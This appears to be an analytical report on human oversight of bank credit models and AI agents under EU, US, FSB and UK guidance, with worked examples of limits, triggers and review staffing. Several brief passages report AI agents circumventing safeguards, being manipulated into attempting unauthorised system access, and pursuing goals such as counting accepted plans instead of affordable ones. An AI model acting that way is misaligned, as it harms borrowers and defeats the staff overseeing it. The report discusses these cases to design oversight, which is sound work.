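Knight's loss averaged about $170,000 a second. To limit the loss to $10 million, it would have had to complete all three steps within 59 seconds. Citigroup's trader took more than ten minutes to notice the mistake and another three and a half to find and cancel the basket. At Knight's rate, those last three and a half minutes alone would have cost about $36 million. This calculation is simplified, because Knight's loss depended partly on the prices at which it later closed its positions, but the gap between 59 seconds and more than 13 minutes is too large for that to matter.

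When a system could cause more than the tolerable harm before people can react, software has to stop it first, and people then decide whether to restart it. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic block at the account's $2 million limit would have acted within about a second. People would still have had to choose the limit, test it and investigate before trading resumed. AI agents that make payments or trade could need similar limits.

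Lending is much slower. The bank in the worked example receives 400 applications a day, or 50 an hour over an eight-hour day. If its model suddenly refused every applicant and the manager took two hours to react, about 80 people would get a refusal they would not otherwise have got. The bank could reopen all those cases the next morning.

A fault that approved everyone would be harder to reverse, because EU consumer credit law generally prevents a lender from cancelling a loan over its own faulty assessment. An automatic limit makes sense for this fault, such as pausing the model after 30 approvals in a row. The model normally approves 70% of applicants, so this limit would cause a false alarm less than once a year if applications arrive in random order. If the model began to approve everyone, the pause would come after about 36 minutes.

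Neither safeguard would catch the outdated register entries, which cause fewer than two wrong refusals per working day. People have plenty of time to react to these errors, but nothing prompts them to.

### A safe state for lending

A broker that stops trading loses business, but many of its customers can trade elsewhere within minutes. When a lender stops its model, people who need money may have to wait for days. The safest option therefore depends on whom the fault harms and how many other people would be delayed by stopping.

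If the fault causes only wrong refusals, the bank in the worked example can hold refusals for officers to review and keep approving other applications automatically. The applicants who wait would not have got a loan that day anyway. A complete stop would also delay everyone the model would have approved within a minute.

If the fault causes wrong approvals, the bank should hold approvals instead. That would delay up to 280 people a day, so the bank might keep approving small loans and hold the larger ones, where a mistake could leave a borrower with more debt than they can repay. If nobody knows which way the model is failing, pausing all new decisions for a few hours is probably the least harmful choice.

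If the same model sets overdraft limits for existing customers, suspending it should leave their current limits in place, since a sudden cut could make someone's rent payment fail. The bank should tell new applicants that their application is on hold and when to expect an answer, so that someone with a broken boiler can decide whether to wait or try another lender.

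## How bank supervisors' own rules treat oversight

Supervisors were inspecting banks' models long before the EU passed the AI Act. They can ask who may overrule a credit model, and they can demand changes before anyone is harmed. In the EU, these powers will continue alongside the Act. The United States has no federal counterpart to the Act, so it relies more on supervisory guidance, which the agencies made less demanding in April 2026.

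### How the AI Act fits with banking law

In 2025, to check whether the AI Act clashes with the rules banks already follow, the EBA listed the obligations in banking and payments law that cover the same matters as the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It sent the results to the European Commission's departments for financial services and digital policy in the annex to a letter of 21 November. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA letter outcome of EBA's AI Act mapping exercise* (2025), a law-firm blog post, the annex includes requirements for which the Act offers banks no derogation or other synergy.

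The EBA found no significant contradictions between the AI Act and banking law, but compatible rules can still require a bank to do similar work twice. A derogation would avoid this by letting compliance with a banking rule count as compliance with the Act. The Act does this for most of a provider's quality management duties, but it grants banks no targeted derogation on human oversight, even though banking law already covers much of the subject. A bank that relies on its existing credit procedures to satisfy Article 14 therefore has to show that they give its staff the abilities the article lists.

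The annex matches the oversight requirement with provisions that include the EBA's guidelines on loan origination and on internal governance. The loan origination guidelines cover automated credit models directly. Under them, banks should understand a model's assumptions and limitations, monitor its results, and have procedures for overrides and escalation. The internal governance guidelines cover the organisation around the model, including who is responsible for what and how the bank approves significant changes.

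| What Article 14 requires people to be able to do | What the EBA's guidelines already ask of banks | What a lender may still have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the model's limits and notice anomalies | Understand the model and monitor its performance | The same knowledge among credit officers, not only developers |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Use expert judgement and critical analysis | A test of whether officers notice wrong scores |
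| Interpret the output | Consider an interpretable model if users need explanations | A screen that lists the reasons for each score |
| Override or reverse an output | Have procedures for overrides and escalation | A way to reopen refusals |
| Stop the system safely | Correct problems promptly and plan for business continuity | A rehearsed switch to manual decisions |

The gaps in the last column result partly from different aims. The EBA's guidelines cover bias and consumer protection, but their main aim is to keep banks from making bad loans. If a bank let officers refuse applicants the model had approved, but not approve applicants it had refused, a supervisor worried about defaults might accept the arrangement, even though it would not help the woman with the repaid car loan.

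### The three lines of defence

The internal governance guidelines divide responsibility for risk among three groups, known as the lines of defence. The first line is the business that takes the risk, in this case the lending department. The second line, risk management and compliance, sets limits and checks the business independently. The third line, internal audit, examines the other two and reports to the board.

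In the worked example, the credit officers, the head of consumer lending and the manager responsible for the model belong to the first line. Normally, only they can give a refused applicant her loan. The validators belong to the second line, and the credit risk committee usually brings both lines together. Developers are harder to place because many banks employ them in the risk department. If the validators report to the same manager as these developers, the second line is in effect checking its own work.

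An outdated register entry could get past all three lines. The officers never see applications that score below 560. A validator could discover the register's delay before launch, or a checker could find it later by sampling refusals. An auditor would probably not look at individual entries but could notice that nobody had sampled refusals for two quarters.

If each line independently caught half of all faults, only one fault in eight would get past all three. In practice, the lines often rely on the same information. For example, the validators and auditors might both start from the developers' list of known data problems. If the register's delay is not on that list, neither group is likely to look for it, and the extra lines add little protection against it.

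The third line also depends on the first line to act on its findings. Citigroup's auditors pointed out the lack of checks on traders' overrides more than 20 months before the $444 billion order.

### Who will supervise banks under the AI Act

The Act makes the national financial supervisor the default market surveillance authority for high-risk systems directly connected with financial services. A member state can choose another body if the authorities coordinate their work. In Germany, the government's draft implementing law assigns the financial sector to BaFin and most other fields to the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy. BaFin would then oversee a bank's credit model, while the Federal Network Agency would probably oversee software the same bank uses to select job applicants.

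The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the financial soundness of the largest banks in the euro area, but it will not enforce the AI Act. National authorities must tell the ECB about findings that could matter for its supervision. If a large German bank refuses people because of outdated register entries, BaFin could therefore ask about the powers of the bank's officers, and the ECB could ask about the bank's control of data. A data protection authority would handle complaints about automated decisions. Unless that authority passes on what it learns, BaFin may not notice that twenty separate complaints have the same cause.

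The ECB has looked at how banks manage their AI systems and found that only a few effectively applied data management standards and adapted them to AI models, according to *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services*, a commentary by the law firm Linklaters. Banks were listing their AI systems, assessing their own compliance with the Act and setting up procedures for new uses. The ECB plans to follow up on data quality and continue monitoring governance and risk management.

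The weakness in data management limits what reviewers can do. An officer's screen can show that the register data are six weeks old only if someone has stored the date of the data. If that date is missing, training the officer or widening the power to override will not reveal how old the data are.

Supervisors also want banks to be able to recover when controls fail. In October 2026, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that the ECB and the Bank of England were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. The article's sources said the supervisors feared that AI advances could disrupt financial markets sooner than they had expected.

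### Effective challenge in the 2011 US guidance

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk in April 2011. The Federal Reserve's version, SR 11-7, became the standard reference for how large banks test and control their models. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017.

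The guidance centred on "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get them fixed. Effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence.

Suppose a validator finds that the credit register lags several weeks behind events, and the developers reply that this affects only 2% of refusals. The validator needs the competence to check that figure. Her incentives should not favour a quick launch, as they would if her bonus depended on the number of loans. She also needs enough influence to make the committee postpone the launch or order a repair, because otherwise nobody may act on her finding.

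These conditions resemble the ones Sterz and colleagues set for overseers of AI systems. Influence is a form of causal power, and competence contributes to epistemic access. The guidance also covered incentives, which Article 14 of the AI Act leaves out. But effective challenge concerns the model as a whole. A successful challenge before launch may prevent hundreds of wrong refusals, but the challenger has no role when an applicant complains.

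### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. They also withdrew their 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin published the same day, also withdrew the agency's handbook on model risk and its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

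| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks it mainly concerns | Banks of any size, in proportion to their use of models | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that turn data into estimates | Only complex ones, without simple arithmetic or purely rule-based software |
| Periodic review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
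| Effective challenge | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, independence, and standing and influence |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies say the guidance may also be relevant to a bank below the $30 billion threshold if it has many complex models or unusual activities. The AI Act's credit-scoring duties, by contrast, apply to banks of any size.

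The agencies keep effective challenge in the new text and apply it throughout a model's life. Those who carry it out need appropriate expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change. The agencies mention incentives separately, as a possible conflict of interest between developers and validators. They also state that the quality of validation depends on its rigour, not on how the bank is organised. A small team may find this sensible, since a separate department can still do poor work. But a bank could also use it to justify leaving validation to people close to the developers, and outsiders can hardly judge how objective those people are.

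Banks now have more freedom to match their controls to a model's importance, which they judge by its purpose and how much business depends on its output. If a bank considers a model immaterial, it may only need to keep a record of it and watch for changes that would make it material. Validation generally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent need may start using the model earlier if it tells those affected about the model's limitations and adds controls. For the worked credit model, it would be sensible to send every refusal to an officer until validation is complete.

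The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, so it is a weak safeguard for refused applicants. In the worked example, outdated register entries cause 400 wrong refusals a year. Even if all 400 applicants would have repaid and earned the bank €600 each, the bank would forgo only €240,000, which is very little for a bank of the size the guidance is meant for. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act still protects American applicants by prohibiting discrimination and entitling them to the reasons for a refusal.

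The American text may be clearer than the AI Act about simple scorecards. It excludes rule-based software only if the design is not based on statistical, economic or financial theory. A points table that developers derived from past loans by logistic regression has a statistical basis, so the exclusion would not apply. A bank could still argue that the table is not complex enough to be a model.

The agencies say they will not criticise a bank solely for failing to follow the guidance, which sets no enforceable standards. They can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. An examiner who finds that nobody has validated a credit model therefore has to explain what danger this creates, rather than simply cite the missing validation.

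### The case for a lighter approach

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has been the most prominent advocate of lighter rules. She wants regulators to scale back oversight requirements for smaller institutions, according to *Fed's Bowman pushes for lighter-touch AI oversight at smaller firms* (Randall, 2026). *Fed's Bowman* (Campbell, 2026) reports that she also argues that banks should decide for themselves how best to use new technology and that AI can expand access to credit.

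Strict controls on models can leave customers worse off if they keep a bank from using a better one. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* describes SR 11-7 as a defence against bad models and SR 26-2 as an acknowledgement of the risk of not using models. In the car lending experiment, the algorithm's loans had fewer defaults than those of human underwriters, which supports this concern. A bank that spends a year validating such a model keeps making worse lending decisions during that year.

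The old guidance, SR 11-7, also drew a procedural objection. According to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, considered it a rule in substance. If so, the agencies had in effect regulated banks without following the procedure for rules. The new text makes its status clear. The American Bankers Association, the industry's main lobby group, welcomed the change.

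The argument for exempting small banks is weaker if we consider their customers. An applicant refused by a bank with $5 billion in assets is no better off than one refused by a bank ten times as large. Small banks also often buy their models. If 200 of them use the same supplier's credit model, and a fault in it makes each bank turn away 50 people a year, 10,000 people a year are affected, but no single bank has a large problem. SR 26-2 recommends that banks validate and monitor purchased models, even when the supplier withholds the code, but the banks least likely to have the staff for this are mostly outside its main audience.

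### The gap for generative and agentic AI

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and AI agents from the guidance because the agencies consider both new and quickly changing. The agencies add that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for any tool the guidance does not cover.

The guidance may cover only some of the models used in a single loan decision. Suppose a language model reads an applicant's payslips and passes a monthly income of €3,200 to a conventional credit model. The guidance covers the credit model but not the language model. A careful validator would still test the income figure, because the guidance asks banks to consider the quality of a model's inputs. But the guidance doesn't explain how to validate a system that may read the same payslip differently the next day.

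American Banker's article on the unanswered questions points out that banks have to work out much of this for themselves. It cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI increased by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left significant gaps. The increase started from a very low level because generative AI was barely in commercial use in 2021. The figure also covers the whole economy, so it is of little use for judging banks in particular.

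In April the agencies promised to ask the public for information "in the near future" about model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The request was still planned on 9 July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy's commentary. The agencies appear not to have issued it by early December. A request for information only gathers views, so common guidance from the three agencies is probably still a long way off.

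Anand and colleagues reported in October that three top regulators, including the Federal Reserve, have already been asking banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. Banks have to answer without any joint guidance on what a good answer would contain.

Other officials have tried to fill the gap. In September, the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, gave them a set of questions, documents and risk tiers for inspecting AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). That month, state attorneys general urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks because she was concerned that they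 could obstruct oversight as AI-related risks grow, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

The OCC went furthest among the federal agencies. On 4 November, it published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework its examiners can use to evaluate generative and agentic AI. The title uses a recent executive order's new name for ordinary AI. The framework covers credit decisions, payments and fraud detection, among other uses.

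Under the framework, a bank may classify each system's risk by the consequences of failure, how much the system does on its own and how closely people oversee it. These factors matter more than technical sophistication. For example, the OCC (2026) notes that a simple rule-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. This improves on SR 26-2, whose definition of a model excludes purely rule-based software no matter how much money it can move.

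The OCC's framework also covers humans in and on the loop. According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, how closely people are involved may depend on the possible consequences, how autonomous the system is, how many actions it takes and whether they can be reversed.

However, the framework creates no enforceable standards or new supervisory expectations, and only the OCC, one of the three federal agencies, issued it. In its cautious wording, a bank "may" document when a person has to review an output and "may" test how it would suspend a system. The list is useful to banks that want to do the work, but banks can treat the topics as suggestions. Still, the OCC plans to update the framework regularly, which weakens the argument that the technology changes too fast for any guidance.

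### Human checks and job cuts

The oversight that supervisors demand depends on banks employing enough people to carry it out. In interviews published by Insurance Journal in May 2026, the EBA called for human checks at several points in a chain of AI processes. But European banks plan to employ fewer people. ABN Amro announced in November 2025 that it would cut 5,200 full-time jobs between 2024 and 2028, partly through automation. Around the turn of the year, Morgan Stanley analysts estimated that European banks could cut more than 200,000 jobs by 2030. They expected many of the cuts to be in back offices, risk management and compliance, areas that include much of the second line of defence.

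Banks argue, as the OCC does in its framework, that AI takes over routine work and leaves staff more time for cases that need judgement. Unions do not reject the technology, but they want protection for the people who work with it. In 2024 UNI Europa Finance, which represents bank employees' unions, signed a joint declaration with European banking associations. The declaration supports keeping humans in control of AI, retraining staff and involving employee representatives, but it does not specify how many people human control requires.

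The answer depends heavily on the kind of check. Suppose a loan application passes through four AI processes, which read the documents, estimate spending, calculate a score and write the decision letter. If each independently makes a mistake in 2% of files, about 8% of files contain at least one. An officer who sees only the finished letter may be unable to tell that the first process misread a payslip.

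Checking every file after each process would catch more of these mistakes, but at five minutes a check, 100,000 applications a year would take over 33,000 hours, or full-time work for about 22 people. Checking a random sample of 400 files after each process every quarter would take about 530 hours a year, roughly a third of one person's time. Each sample should contain about eight mistakes, which is enough to reveal a recurring fault, but sampling would not help most of the applicants the fault affects.

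So a bank could cut jobs and still have people check several points in the chain if they checked only a sample of files, but not if supervisors or courts required a person to examine every file. The EBA's remarks do not make clear which kind of checking it means, and banks have an incentive to assume that sampling is enough because it costs less.

Job cuts can also remove people a bank needs only occasionally. The lender in the worked example has two credit officers for 40 referred files a day. If it cut one of those jobs, the time available for each file would fall from 18 minutes to nine. During a partial suspension of the model, the lender needs five officers to review 120 files a day, and it planned to borrow three from other departments. If those departments had also shrunk and had no one to lend, the one remaining officer could read about 24 files a day, and the backlog would grow by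 96 a day.

A staffing plan based on normal days will miss this, because the three borrowed employees appear to have no role in running the model. A supervisor could ask the bank to name the people who would take over if it suspended the model tomorrow, then check whether they still work there.

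## AI agents and the Financial Stability Board's 2026 guidance

A credit model produces one score per application, so a bank can work out how many officers it would need to do the work without the model. The workload is harder to predict with an AI agent, which may take dozens of actions on a single case. Suppose the lender in the worked example introduces an agent that arranges repayment plans for borrowers who have missed a payment. The agent reads the borrower's account, asks about income, estimates what the borrower can afford, proposes a plan, changes the payment schedule and sends a confirmation.

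*Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (Reuters, December 2025) reported that NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were preparing trials of agents with retail customers. A June 2026 report from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That autonomy could range from sorting emails to moving money, so the 93% figure is a poor measure of risk.

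US regulators left AI agents out of SR 26-2. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard-setters, included them in guidance that it drafted in June 2026 and completed in October.

### Why agents strain oversight built for single outputs

Suppose a borrower who owes €6,000 and pays €250 a month loses some of his shifts and misses a payment. The agent proposes that he pay €150 a month for the next six months. He can afford only €90, but the agent overestimated his income because it used three months of account records that included a holiday bonus. An employee who sees only the proposal would probably find it reasonable. To find the mistake, the employee would have to check the agent's earlier steps.

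Small error rates add up over an agent's steps, as they do in the chain of four AI processes. If an agent takes 20 steps and each independently has a 1% chance of going wrong, about 18% of cases will contain at least one error, though many of these errors will be harmless.

Agents also work quickly. If this one settles 300 cases overnight, the borrowers will have their confirmations before staff arrive in the morning. Staff can restore a payment schedule within seconds, but they cannot undo what a borrower has already done in response to the confirmation, such as borrowing from a relative to meet the first instalment.

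Several agents can make matters worse even if none of them malfunctions. Suppose a second agent manages overdraft limits. It treats the borrower's smaller loan payments as a sign of financial trouble and lowers his limit. His next instalment then fails, and the repayment agent records a broken plan. An employee who reviewed either agent alone would see a defensible decision, so someone has to review their combined effect on the customer.

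### Twelve voluntary practices

The FSB published its draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), on 10 June and took comments until 22 July. Respondents included the American Bankers Association and the Association of German Banks (FSB, 2026). The final version followed on 15 October.

DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the 12 practices in the guidance. Four concern the whole organisation: the board's strategic direction and oversight, governance and accountability, the management of AI risks within the existing risk framework, and the ability to adapt as the technology changes. The other eight cover the lifecycle of an AI system. The right-hand column applies them to the repayment agent.

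| Lifecycle practice | What the lender might do |
|---|---|
| 5. Risk assessment | Reassess the agent whenever it gains a new power, such as changing payment dates |
| 6. Technology selection | Consider whether a fixed table of repayment plans would be enough |
| 7. Data governance | Check that income records are complete and recent |
| 8. Explainability and transparency | Show staff which income and expenses led to the proposed payment |
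| 9. Performance management | Measure whether borrowers can keep up with their plans |
| 10. Human oversight | Match supervision to the risk of what the agent does |
| 11. Cyber and ICT security | Give the agent access only to the records it needs |
| 12. Third-party risk management | Find out how the supplier tests its updates |

The guidance is not binding. In the draft, the FSB calls the practices a menu and says they do not create an international standard or release a bank from local law. A small bank, or one that uses AI only for minor tasks, may adopt the relevant practices and adapt them. Supervisors could still use the list informally, and the law firm Skadden expects it to influence supervisors' work (*The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026). A supervisor could not fine the lender for departing from practice 10, but could ask why it oversees its agent less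 closely than other banks do.

Testing under practice 9 is harder for an agent than for a credit model. The FSB notes in the draft that a small change in the wording of a request can significantly change a language model's output, and that a system that can do a task may not do it consistently. The lender could test for this by running the same borrower's case 20 times. If the agent proposed €150 in 17 runs and €210 in three, it would not be ready to act alone, even though its average proposal might look sensible. Monitoring after launch also has to cover the agent's actions and their consequences, because a polite and accurate letter can still confirm a bad plan.

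In one FSB case study, a large international bank postponed a machine-learning model for trading after tests showed that it did not consistently outperform the bank's existing non-AI model and that its training data did not represent the data it would process in use. When results are poor, the FSB allows a bank to increase human oversight, but says that in many cases this may be only a temporary measure until the bank deals with the cause. That caution matters because, as Green warned, a promise of human review can become an excuse to launch a faulty system.

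### What the practice on human oversight contains

Under practice 10 in the June draft, banks should match oversight to how important, risky, autonomous, complex and explainable each use of AI is. The FSB considers oversight effective if it has a tangible benefit, such as better decisions, less harm or redress for customers. The people responsible need "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene".

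The FSB suggests measuring the quality of employees' oversight decisions to create the right incentives. The lender could judge staff by how many of the plans they approved proved affordable, rather than by how many requests they handled. It should also record overrides, use them to improve the agent and the review process, and check whether reviewers are effective. If it buys the agent, it should find out before signing the contract how well the design supports oversight by its own staff and whether the supplier oversees updates.

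The FSB describes six common forms of oversight.

| Form | What people do | Example for the repayment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approve every decision | An employee confirms each plan |
| AI in the loop | Respond to alerts from software that helps them monitor the system | A second program flags plans that leave too little money for rent |
| Human on the loop | Step in periodically or when necessary | An employee takes over if the agent is unsure |
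| Human in command | Set the system's autonomy and limits | The head of collections decides which plans the agent may offer |
| Kill switch | Halt the system or restrict what it can do | Staff let the agent draft plans but not agree them |
| Contestability | Reconsider outcomes when customers object | A borrower asks a person to review a refused plan |

The lender would need several of these at once. The trading failures showed that a kill switch needs a trigger, someone with the authority to use it and a working fallback. A safe fallback for the repayment agent would leave agreed plans in place, stop reminders and hold new cases for staff.

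The FSB also wants banks to assign post-launch monitoring to people who did not design or develop the system. Banks should record who is responsible at each stage of the lifecycle and train those people for that stage.

The draft has a longer list of measures for agents and generative AI. A bank can give each agent its own identifier so that staff can trace its actions. It can also define which actions an agent must never take and which require approval, and limit the agent's contact with other systems until the bank is confident that the agent uses them safely. Where customers' money is involved, the bank can require one or two people to approve transactions above a certain value, or have a person carry out the payment. Staff should try to make the agent break its limits before and after launch, and test how it behaves with other agents.

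Banks should also study reviewers' decisions for signs of rubber-stamping and for frequent overrides with the same reason. Such overrides may mean that the agent is pursuing the wrong goal.

### What changed between June and October

The final guidance puts more weight than the draft on approval before an agent acts. According to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), the FSB now wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when agents must seek human approval. The draft mentioned approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside an agent's original scope, but only as one measure in a long list. It used the word "triggers" instead for the point at which a bank switches from one form of oversight to another.

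With a clear trigger, the agent does not have to make the difficult judgement of which cases need human review. If the lender tells its agent to ask for help with "unusual" cases, the agent that mistook a bonus for regular pay will not flag the case. A rule that every plan longer than three months needs approval would send the case to an employee regardless of the agent's assessment.

The FSB also strengthened its recommendations for higher-risk uses, where it wants more intensive human oversight. DIGIT reports that other revisions covered documentation, transparency and outside suppliers.

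Most visibly, the FSB removed its June suggestion that banks adapt their human resources controls to agents and treat them as "synthetic employees". The comparison is useful in practice because agents, like employees, should have an identity, limited access rights, a manager and a record of their work. But it encourages managers to assume that agents understand the purpose of a task, which they may not. An employee with a target for the number of agreed plans would usually realise that an unaffordable plan is pointless, whereas an agent might simply learn which plans people accept most quickly.

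Reuters reports that the FSB removed the suggestion and now asks firms to recognise that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways". By then, policymakers had seen several incidents of AI systems circumventing safeguards. DIGIT describes a case study from the final report in which a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to access systems without authorisation.

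### An agent that arranges repayment plans

The lender can turn these recommendations into a list of permissions. The amounts are invented, and another bank could reasonably choose different ones.

| Action | Permission | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the borrower's loan and current account | Alone | The agent needs these records to propose a plan |
| Pause reminders for 14 days | Alone | Staff can easily reverse it |
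| Lower payments for up to three months and defer no more than €300 | Alone | A mistake would be small and short-lived |
| Agree a longer plan or defer more | Approval | The borrower may be committed for months to payments he cannot afford |
| Refuse a request for a plan | Approval | A wrong refusal could push the borrower into default |
| Propose a plan after the borrower mentions illness, bereavement or gambling | Approval | The borrower may need a different kind of help |
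| Report arrears to the credit register | Approval | Other lenders may act on a wrong entry before the bank corrects it |
| Take money from the borrower's current account | Barred | A wrong payment could leave him unable to pay rent |
| Use the credit model's score | Barred | The head of consumer lending excluded debt collection from the score's uses |
| Grant new credit or change its own limits | Barred | Only people should extend the agent's powers |

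The proposed plan of €150 a month for six months defers €600, so it goes to an employee. She notices that one of the three monthly income figures is much higher than the others and asks the borrower about it. They agree on €90 a month instead, which defers €960 and, ignoring interest, extends the loan by about four months.

The bank should use access rights to prevent the barred actions, because an agent may misread a written instruction, and an outsider may persuade it to ignore one. In the draft, the FSB recommends least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions it needs for its task. If the repayment agent has no credentials for the payment system, it cannot take money from an account, however it interprets its goal.

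The €300 limit also has to apply to each borrower's total over a year. Otherwise the agent could agree a three-month plan that defers €300, renew it twice and defer €900 without asking anyone. ESMA wants trading firms to limit the running total of orders for the same reason. An hourly limit on the number of plans would also stop the agent if a fault made it offer reductions to everyone.

The log for each case should contain the agent's identifier and software version, the records it opened and their dates, its estimates of income and expenses, and the messages it sent. If a person approved the plan, the log should also include which trigger applied, what information the person saw, how long they spent on it and why they agreed. Staff can use the list of opened records to spot an agent that has begun opening records it doesn't need, such as the account of the borrower's partner.

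The FSB also suggests recording the agent's reasoning at each decision and its definition of success. The reasoning can help an employee follow a case, but it may not reflect what produced the agent's output. The definition of success is easier to check. If the agent counts every accepted plan as a success, it will appear to perform well until borrowers start missing the new payments, so the lender should later add to the log whether each borrower kept up with the plan.

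### How too many requests bring back inattentive review

If a cautious manager requires a person to approve everything the agent does outside the bank's own records, that person might have little more than a minute for each request. Suppose 2,000 borrowers miss a payment each month, and the agent needs approval before it writes to the borrower, before it changes the schedule and before it confirms the plan. That makes 6,000 requests a month. One employee with six hours a day for these requests has 126 hours a month, or about 76 seconds per request.

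Suppose also that the agent would propose a harmful plan in 60 of the 2,000 cases, and that one request in each of those cases would reveal the problem. The employee should then refuse only 1% of all requests, and so has even less reason to stay alert than an analyst who handles money-laundering alerts.

With risk-based triggers, the employee might receive one request in each of 400 cases and have almost 19 minutes per request. The shares of harmful plans she catches are assumptions.

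| | Approve every outside action | Risk-based triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a month | 6,000 | 400 |
| Time for each request | 76 seconds | 19 minutes |
| Harmful plans that reach her | 60 | 45 |
| Share she catches | 20% | 60% |
| Harmful plans she stops | 12 | 27 |

The triggers miss 15 of the 60 harmful plans, but she stops more than twice as many as before. This advantage depends on good triggers. If they sent her only 20 of the harmful plans, she would stop 12, the same number as when she reviewed every plan in a hurry.

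To find what the triggers miss, the bank has to review cases the agent handled alone. A random sample of 200 of those 1,600 cases each month would contain about two harmful plans. That is too few to measure the error rate precisely, but over several months staff might notice a common cause, such as seasonal bonuses. At 19 minutes a case, reviewing the sample would take 63 hours a month, half of another employee's reading time.

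Triggers also tend to accumulate, because adding one after a complaint makes a manager look responsible, while removing one is a risk. Five new triggers that each produced 200 extra requests would cut the time reviewers have for each request from 19 minutes to just over five. The lender should therefore review its triggers regularly and drop those that have not uncovered any problems. Before dropping a trigger, it should plant a few errors to check that reviewers would have noticed a problem.

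### The dispute over the human in the loop

Some financial authorities doubt that a human in the loop can remain the main control over AI agents. According to Aveni, which sells AI software to financial firms, the Bank of England thinks that agents are challenging the very concept of a human in the loop, and that banks' traditional way of validating models will not be sustainable as such systems multiply. *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, an article in The Asian Banker, describes the FSB's June recommendations as a response to the limits of human review at scale.

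In that draft, the FSB accepts that machines may do most of the active monitoring, but it leaves "ultimate accountability" with the institution and the individuals in charge. It expects banks to need more automated monitoring as they adopt more AI systems.

The case for software that monitors agents is strong where people would have only 76 seconds. But the software may make the same mistakes as the agent, especially if both use the same underlying language model. Suppose it normally catches 90% of harmful plans. It would then miss six of the 60 a month. But if 20 of the 60 result from a misunderstanding that both systems share, such as treating a bonus as regular pay, it would catch none of those and 36 of the other 40, so 24 harmful plans would get through.

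An executive cannot read 2,000 plans a month, but she can decide how much the agent may do alone, how many people supervise it and when they must stop it, so it is fair to hold her accountable for those decisions. However, disciplining her months later will not help a borrower who needs someone to change his plan before the next payment is due. Human approval of the riskiest actions, review of a sample of the rest and a right to ask for a person would serve him better than accountability alone, and the FSB's final guidance allows all three.

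Industry bodies are mainly worried about inflexible rules. In its response to the draft, the Global Financial Markets Association asked the FSB to keep its approach proportionate, technology-neutral and principles-based (GFMA, 2026). It did not want authorities to turn the draft's practices and case studies into requirements. The approval figures support part of this argument, because requiring a person to approve every action could make oversight worse.

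The trade body UK Finance (2025) supports adequate human oversight of agents but says it is currently unclear how existing principles apply to them, particularly on liability and definitions. Under principles alone, a bank with one reviewer might also set its triggers to produce only as many requests as that reviewer can handle. Supervisors could avoid both problems by letting banks choose their own triggers and requiring evidence that they work, such as the results of sampling and planted errors.

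### The UK's guidance for firms

The UK has chosen to apply its existing rules to AI. In January 2026 the FCA launched the Mills Review of AI in retail financial services. Its report makes seven recommendations and leaves two central regimes unchanged, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*. The Senior Managers Regime makes named executives answerable for their parts of a firm, and the Consumer Duty requires firms to seek good outcomes for retail customers. The law firm expects the FCA to clarify how both regimes apply to autonomous AI.

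The review rejected a separate rulebook for AI and found the current framework broadly fit for purpose for now. The law firm Slaughter and May asks whether that conclusion will hold when there is no longer a human in the loop. Freshfields (2026), another law firm, reads much of the review as preparation for a market in which customers delegate tasks to AI instead of just getting help from it. Demand appears strongest for complex or high-stakes matters, including debt advice.

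On 19 October, four days after the FSB's final report, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws on its supervision, its contacts with the industry and its AI Lab, where firms can test AI systems with the regulator's support. In a summary published as LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins describes the guidance as a way to help firms apply the existing framework to AI. Examples suit this purpose because a lender cannot tell from a principle such as "good outcomes" whether 76 seconds is enough to review a repayment plan.

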